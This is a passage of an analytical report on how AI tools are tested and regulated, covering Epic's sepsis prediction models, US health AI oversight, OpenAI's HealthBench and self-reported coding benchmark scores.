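The California State Auditor recommends that, if the State Bar develops its own bar exam, it assign different stages of the work to different contractors, require independent review and approval, and formally supervise any contractor that still has several roles. Under these rules, someone other than the author of the AI-written questions would have decided which ones counted toward scores, although the questions themselves would not have been better.

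The State Bar agreed with all six of the audit's recommendations while disputing some of its findings. It says it has since put its psychometric work out to competitive bidding. But it promised to separate the roles only if the Supreme Court orders it to develop its own bar exam or a California-specific part of a national one.

Six days after the audit appeared, the court adopted the NCBE's new national exam, starting in July 2028 (Balassone, 2026, *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*). It also requested a proposal by 26 February 2027 for a California component, so the promise may still take effect. The promise does not cover the first-year law students' exam, for which the State Bar has its own bank of questions.

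## The Epic sepsis model: a vendor's definition of success

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test confirms it. Doctors often know only afterwards who had it, and they may still disagree about when it began. Anyone who tests software that predicts sepsis therefore has to choose a definition first, and that choice can decide the result.

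### How the model spread

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, and by 2021 more than half of US hospitals and health systems used it. The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a formula that combines a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures into a score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

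Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's internal documents, and results it reported jointly with some customers, gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. By June 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

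The model was easy to adopt because it came with the records system, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that it did not need federal review. Epic also offered hospitals incentives of up to $1 million to use its algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The programme still exists, with broader criteria, and one Louisiana health system received $755,000 in 2026. These incentives give hospitals less reason to test a model strictly.

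### The 2021 Michigan study

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which they called the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), well below Epic's range.

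They also counted the alerts the model would have sent at a score of 6 or higher. The other figures in this table are calculated from their totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, a recall of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so its precision was 12%, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Those flags covered 18% of all hospitalisations. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught a little less than twice as many as chance would have.

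In the study, 95% of the hospitalisations without an alert were free of sepsis. This figure sounds much better, but it is simply 100% minus the elusion rate, and a model that never sent an alert would have scored 93%.

### Three choices behind the gap

Epic and the Michigan team differed first in how they defined sepsis. Epic used hospital billing codes. Singh, the study's senior author, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. His team counted a case as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other.

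They also differed on when sepsis begins. In developing the model, Epic set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh pointed out that doctors miss some cases, and those are the ones where a warning would help most.

The third choice was which predictions to count. For example, a patient might have a score of 3 at ten o'clock, when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so the score rises to 9. At eleven, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A tester who counts every prediction before eleven records a correct early warning, while a tester who counts only predictions before the doctor's order records a missed case.

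Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital. They kept the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only how late a prediction could be made and still count. They counted clinicians as already acting once someone had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for patients with suspected sepsis).

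| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first AUC is higher than any Epic had reported, and the last is slightly worse than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so the early alerts, with a precision of 5%, were no better than picking patients at random. The cut-off matters so much because clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases.

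Leakage explains only part of the Epic model's last drop, from 0.62 to 0.47. A model has less information early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The harder task may therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's drop. Kamran and colleagues also scored each patient by the highest prediction before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis may have had more chances to receive a high score, because they stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five.

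*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) had already pointed to the timing problem. It tested the model at five Colorado hospitals, using billing codes as the ground truth. One of its nine authors worked for Epic. The AUC was 0.73, and at a threshold of 5 the model had 66% recall and 44% precision. But the model's score reached that threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Part of the delay may be because the model did not run in those hospitals' emergency departments.

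The 44% precision in Colorado also depends heavily on how sepsis was labelled. Billing codes classed 18% of the hospitalisations as sepsis. If sepsis had been as rare as in the Michigan study, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of about 20%.

Timing alone can produce a larger gap than the one between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but it may not have caused the whole gap, because the patients also differed. A 2023 study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Rescoring Epic's original patients under the Michigan rules would be the direct way to separate these causes, but nobody appears to have done it.

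### Epic's reply

Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. That seems fair, since Kamran and colleagues later got an even higher AUC than Epic did by counting every prediction. But Epic's figures measured something of little use to a hospital.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, a score of 6. It argued that this suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher threshold to reduce false alarms. This is a reasonable point about the 12% precision, but a higher threshold would have lowered the 33% recall further. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

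The company added that hospitals must tune the model before using it. The first version's weights were fixed, however, so hospitals could adjust the threshold and decide who received the alerts, but could not retrain the model on their own patients.

Epic also argued that the model exists to find patients whom doctors would otherwise overlook. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 such patients in the Michigan data, who had sepsis but had not received antibiotics in time. But of the 1,709 patients the model missed, about 40%, or roughly 680, had not received them in time either, by the figures in Healthcare Innovation. The model therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients who most needed a warning, and it sent alerts on 38 hospitalisations for each such patient it flagged.

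Finally, Epic rejected the charge of secrecy, saying its customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. That access helps a hospital with its own data scientists, but outside researchers could not easily check figures that Epic shared only with customers. The Michigan team complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

Better patient outcomes would be stronger evidence for the model than any AUC, and Epic has some evidence of them. Epic told Becker's that deaths from sepsis fell by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale. Healthcare Innovation reports the Prisma reduction as 4%, perhaps meaning percentage points. The Prisma study compared patients before and after the alerts began, so other changes in care could have contributed to the reduction.

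Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* covers stronger evidence, a randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The study found that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when a warning system alerted both clinicians and pharmacists. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no such improvement. A weak predictor may still help if the alert makes staff act faster on what they already suspect.

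### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic changed the features that critics had attacked. The new model learns from each hospital's own records and is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, instead of by billing codes. Epic told Becker's, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first model. But the definition came out in 2016, before hospitals began using that model.

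The main outside test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Wong and Singh, who had found that the first version performed poorly, both co-wrote it. This time the results supported Epic's figures. The company had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four sites measured 0.82 to 0.92.

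The new version also beat the old one at every site on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so even it could score fairly well at some hospitals under the new definition.

The table shows the results by site. To measure precision, the researchers set each site's threshold so that recall would be 60%. The last column is recalculated from their figures.

| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Precision | Sepsis cases excluded | Recall with excluded cases counted as missed |
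|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The second column of AUC figures shows the most important improvement. When the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC barely fell. The new model does not seem to depend on doctors' suspicions the way the old one did.

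The exclusions follow a rule that Epic recommended. Scores in the first hour vary too much without a blood count result, so the researchers discarded those scores and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a result. This resembles leaving the poor scans out of a document review test, except that Wong and colleagues report how many cases they excluded. The rule also has a decent clinical basis, since patients who meet the criteria so soon after arriving are often visibly ill already. But a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases will find that it catches fewer.

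### How much the new scores depend on the test

The new model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing staff its scores. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, and a vendor could honestly quote any of the three.

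The choice of patients made a bigger difference. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank correctly, so including them raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. MetroHealth had the highest AUC in the four-site study, and its median visit lasted only about five hours, so easy cases may have raised its AUC too.

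Testers can also evaluate a model once per patient or on every prediction. A once-per-patient test usually takes the highest score before onset, so a single high score counts as a success even if dozens of others were low. In the four-site study, the new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 when Wong and colleagues evaluated it once per hospital visit, but 0.72 to 0.83 when they evaluated every prediction over the whole stay. Evaluating once per visit suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, while evaluating every prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to answer every alert. Staff at the four sites would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

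Sepsis-3 also depends partly on what doctors did. As Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counted as a case only after clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The ground truth therefore omits patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and an alert that prompts those orders could help create the case it predicted. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change when the four sites introduced the new model. In the silent test in Massachusetts, alerts could not have influenced orders.

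Even an accurate prediction of Sepsis-3 may come after clinicians would already have recommended treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the definition. In the four-site study, the model's correct alerts came a median of about 2 to 10 hours before patients met it, depending on the site. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often an alert would come too late, but they suggest that a model can predict Sepsis-3 accurately and still give doctors little new information.

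Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the new model saves lives. Epic told them that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Epic's testing software

In May 2024 Epic released Seismometer, free software that hospitals can use to test AI models on their own patients. It automates the slowest part of the job, collecting the data and matching it to the model's predictions, and breaks the results down by age, sex and race. At release, it covered predictive models from any vendor but not generative AI. Michigan Medicine, an early user, tested its sepsis model with Seismometer, according to This Week Health's *Epic's Open-Source Tool Designed to Help Evaluate AI Models*.

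Some critics saw a conflict of interest in a vendor supplying the test for its own products. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* that the software works equally well with models Epic didn't help make. The code is public, so outsiders can look for bias in it. The hospital also supplies the data, runs the test and decides what score is good enough, which is a clear improvement on relying on the vendor's information sheet.

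Singh had argued in 2021 that Epic's modelling deserved extra scrutiny because the company both sells its own models and controls the platform on which rival models run. Seismometer makes that scrutiny easier, but the user still has to define sepsis and decide which predictions count. Miller said that the software takes in data on both treatments and outcomes, so a hospital should be able to discard predictions made after doctors had acted. A large teaching hospital will probably know to do this, but a small one without data scientists may accept whatever settings it is given. By Kamran and colleagues' figures for the first model, the choice of cut-off time alone could move the AUC from 0.47 to 0.87.

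## Who sets the tests for health AI: the Coalition for Health AI and US regulators

A hospital that cannot test a sepsis model itself may find that no federal regulator or independent laboratory has tested it either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review much of the software that advises doctors, and a national network of test laboratories, first proposed in 2023, has produced little public testing. From 28 December 2026, federal rules will also no longer require vendors of certified health records to tell hospitals how they validated their predictive tools.

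### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In December 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition, as the agency explains on the page for its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
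- It works with ordinary medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision instead of driving it.
- It is intended to let the professional check the basis of each recommendation, and so not rely mainly on the software.

A reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine easily meets the last criterion, because a nurse can check the record against the vaccination schedule. It is less clear whether a risk score that combines dozens of weighted inputs does. Vendors usually apply the criteria to their own products without asking the FDA first. None of the criteria concerns accuracy, so a tool can be exempt and still miss most cases of the disease it is meant to find.

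The FDA revised its reading of the criteria on 6 January 2026. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency will now ease enforcement for certain software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

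| Software | Status | What the vendor must show the FDA before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finds signs of disease on a scan | Device | Usually that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market |
| Advises patients or caregivers directly | Generally a device | Usually the same |
| Gives a clinician a single recommendation | Device in law, with eased enforcement for some products | Often nothing |
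| Meets all four criteria | Not a device | Nothing |

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that exempt software also escapes the rules that apply after a device goes on sale.

### Evidence for reviewed devices

Even under FDA review, the vendor usually picks the existing device its product is compared with, writes the study protocol and pays for the study. The agency's reviewers can question all of this and ask for more data, which is more than a hospital can usually do.

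Fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices had support from randomised trials, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The figure is less alarming than it seems, because a study of old scans with known diagnoses can establish whether software finds tumours and costs far less than a trial. But such a study cannot establish whether patients do better when doctors use the software.

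On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). That guidance had asked vendors to show that their software's output is linked to the condition, calculated correctly, and useful in the intended patients. Guidance never binds vendors, and the legal standard for devices hasn't changed, but vendors now have more room to argue about what a good study looks like.

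### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) set out to provide the testing that regulators did not. It formed in 2022 as a small group of volunteers. Its founders included people from Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, and its early members included Google and Microsoft. It became a nonprofit in 2024. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* put its membership at 1,240 organisations, including health systems, insurers, start-ups and patient groups. Healthcare Dive later put it at nearly 3,000. It is not clear how much of CHAI's money comes from the technology companies.

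CHAI's first product for buyers was a model card, which it likens to a nutrition label. The vendor fills in a standard form about the tool's purpose, data, performance and known risks. The common format helps hospitals compare products, but the figures still come from the vendor.

The laboratories were meant to check such figures. In December 2023, people from CHAI and two senior federal officials proposed the network in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, in the medical journal JAMA. One official was from the FDA and the other from the office that certifies health records. An assurance laboratory would hold patient data from several hospitals, run a vendor's model on it and report the results. The vendor would still state what the model was supposed to do, but would no longer choose the data or run the test.

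In September 2025 CHAI also published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. The guidance asks hospitals to assign responsibility for AI, check tools for bias, keep monitoring their performance and share reports of safety problems. It is voluntary and does not set a passing score for any type of tool. It gives most of the work to hospitals, including those that CHAI had thought lacked the resources to test AI alone.

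### Disclosing a conflict or not having one

CHAI drafted its rules for the laboratories with the ANSI National Accreditation Board and several would-be laboratories. The rules build on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. They would require laboratories to have high-quality data from varied patients and to protect the vendor's intellectual property.

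Descriptions of the conflict-of-interest rule differ on whether laboratories must disclose conflicts or have none. CHAI's announcement lists "mandatory disclosure" of conflicts between laboratories and developers. But its chief executive, Brian Anderson, promised "trusted, conflict-free evaluations" in Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*, and Healthcare Dive reported that laboratories would have to show they had no conflicts.

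Duke would probably pass the disclosure test and fail the stricter one. It was to host one of the laboratories, and it developed its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. If a laboratory at Duke tested Epic's model, it would be judging a competitor's product. Disclosing this conflict would warn readers of the laboratory's report, but it would not help Epic if the laboratory chose an unfavourable definition of sepsis. A complete ban on conflicts would often exclude the hospitals with the best data and the most experienced staff, because many of them build models.

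A workable rule could let a laboratory with a conflict of interest test products that do not compete with its own. It could also require all laboratories to use the same definition and cut-off time for a given disease, which would leave less room for favouritism. CHAI (2025) devotes a chapter of its certification manual to conflicts of interest.

### How many laboratories operate

Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition Proposes ‘Nutrition Label’ for Health AI* reported that CHAI expected as many as 30 laboratories. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*, Anderson said that 32 sites were under consideration and that CHAI would name the first two by the end of the year, apparently 2024.

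By April 2025 CHAI's manual covered "assurance resources", a broader category that includes companies selling data, software and evaluation services. Two companies that sell such services have described their status in press releases. Gesund.ai announced in *Gesund.ai Joins Forces with the Coalition for Health AI* that it had been certified to provide validation to developers, hospitals and insurers. Pacific AI announced that it had joined the process and was awaiting formal certification.

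At least one provider says it is certified, but there appears to be no public count of working laboratories and no public list of the models they have tested or failed. Laboratories may have tested some models under confidential contracts. That would help the customers who paid for the tests, but nobody else could learn from the results or judge whether the laboratories are strict.

In July 2026 CHAI also started a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). On 2 December, Anderson discussed state "sandboxes", supervised settings for trying out new tools, with Hughes (*CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026). He thinks proving that the tools work is a bigger obstacle for the industry than policy. In saying so three years after the JAMA proposal,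 he comes close to admitting that the laboratories have not yet supplied the proof.

### Shared laboratories or local tests

Supporters of the laboratories worry most about unequal testing. A large teaching hospital can check a model before using it, while a rural hospital has to trust the vendor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands* summarises the JAMA argument that a shared resource would make good testing more evenly available and that independent testers would be less biased.

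Sample-size arithmetic supports them. Estimating a model's recall, the share of sepsis cases it catches, to within five percentage points takes about 385 patients with sepsis. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 5% of them with sepsis, sees 100 such patients a year. It would need almost four years to reach 385, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. A laboratory with data from ten hospitals of that size would have enough in about five months.

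Anderson also argues that people would not get into a car or an aeroplane that independent bodies had not tested, but testing in both industries is less independent than this suggests. US carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the government tests only some models afterwards. Aircraft makers' employees do much of the checking for the aviation regulator. Both industries do have public standards and crash investigators, which health AI mostly lacks.

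Critics of the laboratories feared that large organisations would control their smaller competitors. The health policy analyst Kev Coleman warned that "many institutions qualified to evaluate medical AI are themselves AI developers," according to a news article reposted on the blog meetrajeshwar (2025). Leading House Republicans shared the concern. Jay Obernolte, who chaired a House task force on AI, wrote to senior Biden administration officials three times to object to the laboratories.

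Certification could be especially hard on a start-up, which might have to show its model to a hospital that sells a rival product, pay a fee that would be small for Microsoft, and wait for the result while its money ran out. If hospitals came to expect certification, a laboratory could keep a product off the market without any legal power to ban it. So far, though, buyers don't seem to give the certificate much weight. Coleman's objection does not settle who should do the testing, because he was also wary of leaving it to government officials, who he thought might give in to sensational claims about AI.

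Other researchers would rather have every hospital test models repeatedly on its own patients. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that this recurring local validation should replace one-off external validation, because patients, equipment and working habits differ between hospitals and change over time. For example, the precision of Epic's updated sepsis model was twice as high at one health system as at another, a difference that an average from a national laboratory would have hidden. The two camps overlap, since Michael Pencina and one of his co-authors, Nigam Shah, also helped to found CHAI and co-wrote the JAMA proposal.

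A sensible compromise would be for the laboratory to measure recall precisely on pooled data and for each hospital to then run a smaller check. With 50 sepsis patients, half a year's worth in the example above, a hospital could estimate a recall of 60% to within about 14 percentage points. That is too rough to choose between two good models but enough to notice that a model catches only 30% of cases locally.

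### The disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but vendors have a strong reason to seek it because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

ONC used this position to create a disclosure rule, HTI-1, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 9 January 2024. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these facts covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how it was validated and how well it performed. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks. Under ONC's guide, the duty extended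 to other companies' models if the vendor explicitly offered customers the means to use them.

HTI-1 would have addressed part of the dispute over how Epic tested its first sepsis model, but it required disclosure, not testing. A vendor with no external validation could comply by saying that the information was unavailable. ONC also set no minimum accuracy. Vendors had to inform their users but not the public, so outside researchers gained much less than hospitals did.

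### The removal of the rule

In December 2025, under the Trump administration, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The proposal, HTI-5, would also end the disclosure and risk management duties for predictive tools. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In February, the California Attorney General (2026) wrote to oppose the change, and a large majority of the public comments also opposed it.

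ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 criteria instead of 34, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. However, it still removed the duties on predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that vendors will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or run the required risk management. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties still apply in early December.

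ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. But as some comments pointed out, the people who most need it are those who buy software and check its safety. Low use by clinicians is therefore a good argument only for taking the information off the bedside screen. ONC could have done that and still required that hospitals receive the same facts in a document.

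Cost was another reason. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in total, but that figure includes savings from changes unrelated to AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record vendors, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the AI provisions.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. But many of the tools inside health records are exempt from FDA review, and the FDA had loosened its approach nine months earlier. The anti-discrimination rules address whether a tool treats groups of patients unfairly, not whether it is equally inaccurate for everyone. No federal rule will then require the vendor of an exempt sepsis score to disclose the score's recall or the method used to measure it.

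Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. This should work for a large health system that a vendor wants to keep. A small hospital has less bargaining power, but it could ask for CHAI's model card. Many vendors should be able to complete the card with information they already had to collect.

In Medicare's own use of AI, by contrast, the government is the customer and checks its suppliers. In a pilot called WISeR, six vendors use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit, as Nonalgorithmic relates, show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Of every 100 requests, then, reviewers approved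 22 of the 38 that the AI had not. The AI may be meant to pass doubtful cases to a person, so this is not an error rate. Medicare kept these figures, but the public learned of them only through the lawsuit.

### HealthBench

Chatbots that answer medical questions need a different kind of test, because a good answer can take many forms. OpenAI released one, HealthBench, in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and OpenAI recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries to write the scoring rules.

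Each conversation has its own list of criteria, about ten on average, and each criterion carries positive or negative points. The score for an answer is

score = points earned ÷ total of all positive points

For example, a user describes chest pain and asks whether to wait until morning. The criteria might give 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for calling the pain harmless. An answer that advises emergency care but adds that the pain is probably harmless earns 2 of 15 possible points, or 13%.

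Physicians wrote the criteria, but OpenAI uses its own model, GPT-4.1, to grade whether answers meet them. OpenAI also tested GPT-4.1 and reported that it and another model, o3, outscored physicians who wrote their own answers. OpenAI defends the grading by saying that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

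That is a reasonable defence of the grader's general competence, but it does not rule out favouritism, because a grader can agree with doctors on average and still err mostly in favour of answers that resemble its own. Doctors could check this by regrading a sample of answers from OpenAI's models, rival models and other doctors without knowing the source. The comparison with physicians is also flawed because a checklist rewards answers that mention many things, and doctors seldom write long answers to patients.

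OpenAI also publishes scores on two selections from the test. "Hard" contains conversations that models found difficult, and "Consensus" uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. These are OpenAI's own figures for three of its older models:

| Version of the test | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32% | 58% | 60% |
| Hard | 0% | 30% | 32% |
| Consensus | 89% | 90% | 93% |

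GPT-4o looks almost as good as o3 on the Consensus version and useless on the Hard one. OpenAI published all three figures, but a company could quote only the Consensus figure to make an old model look good, or only the Hard figure to advertise progress.

It also released the conversations and criteria, so outsiders can rerun the test with a different grader. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version in a collection hosted by the UK government's AI testers, lets users choose the grader. The default is GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, so the scores may not match those OpenAI published. Users who keep the default also still have an OpenAI model grading the answers.

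Early outside comment on HealthBench was favourable. Shah, who works on MedHELM, a separate set of medical AI tests, praised the physician-written criteria and the open data in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and said his team looked forward to adding HealthBench to its own work. He was giving an informed opinion of the design, not reporting an independent rerun of the scores. Even a perfect rerun would measure only the quality of written answers, so a hospital would still have to find out whether its doctors and patients make better decisions after reading them.

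## Benchmark scores that AI developers report about themselves

HealthBench is one of dozens of tests, called benchmarks, whose scores AI developers publish when they release a model. Each benchmark has a set of tasks and a scoring rule, so in principle it can be used to compare any two models. Outsiders wrote many of the best-known benchmarks, but developers usually run them on their own models, choose the settings and decide which results to publish.

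### How a coding score is produced

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark from August 2024 until early 2026. Its 500 tasks are based on faults that users reported and programmers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and edits the code. The tester then runs checks that the model hasn't seen, to confirm that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. A task counts as solved only if the code passes every check, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

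A language model can't open files or run programs by itself, so the tester connects it to a harness, which consists of the tools, prompts and control software around the model. In a simple harness, the model requests an action, and the software carries it out and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its work or runs out of budget.

Developers haven't always run all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that Anthropic reported on 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI on 477 for GPT-5. They left out tasks that didn't run reliably on their computers. Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500.

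Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks probably made little difference. Excluding the 16 tasks that Epoch AI omits lowers another tester's score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, where a model would have failed all 23 missing tasks, a model that solved about 382 of 477 tasks (80%) would score 76% on the full set.

The number of attempts can matter more, because counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises the score. Averaging the attempts makes the score steadier without raising it. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model.

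The person who wrote OpenAI's post retiring SWE-bench Verified later compared the settings behind the published scores. Anthropic had given Claude 3.7 a planning tool and dropped it for Claude 4. It turned the model's reasoning mode off for Claude 4 and on again for Opus 4.6. It averaged scores over 5 attempts for one release, 25 for the next and then 5 again. The writer, who was not neutral between the two companies, judged OpenAI more consistent, but the point about Anthropic's changes doesn't depend on that judgement.

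Harnesses affect scores more than any of this. In a newsletter on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Benchmark scores can also depend on the computing resources available during the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and changed only the memory and processor limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another coding benchmark, the score was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model solve tasks by methods that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below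 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

### Two scores for one model

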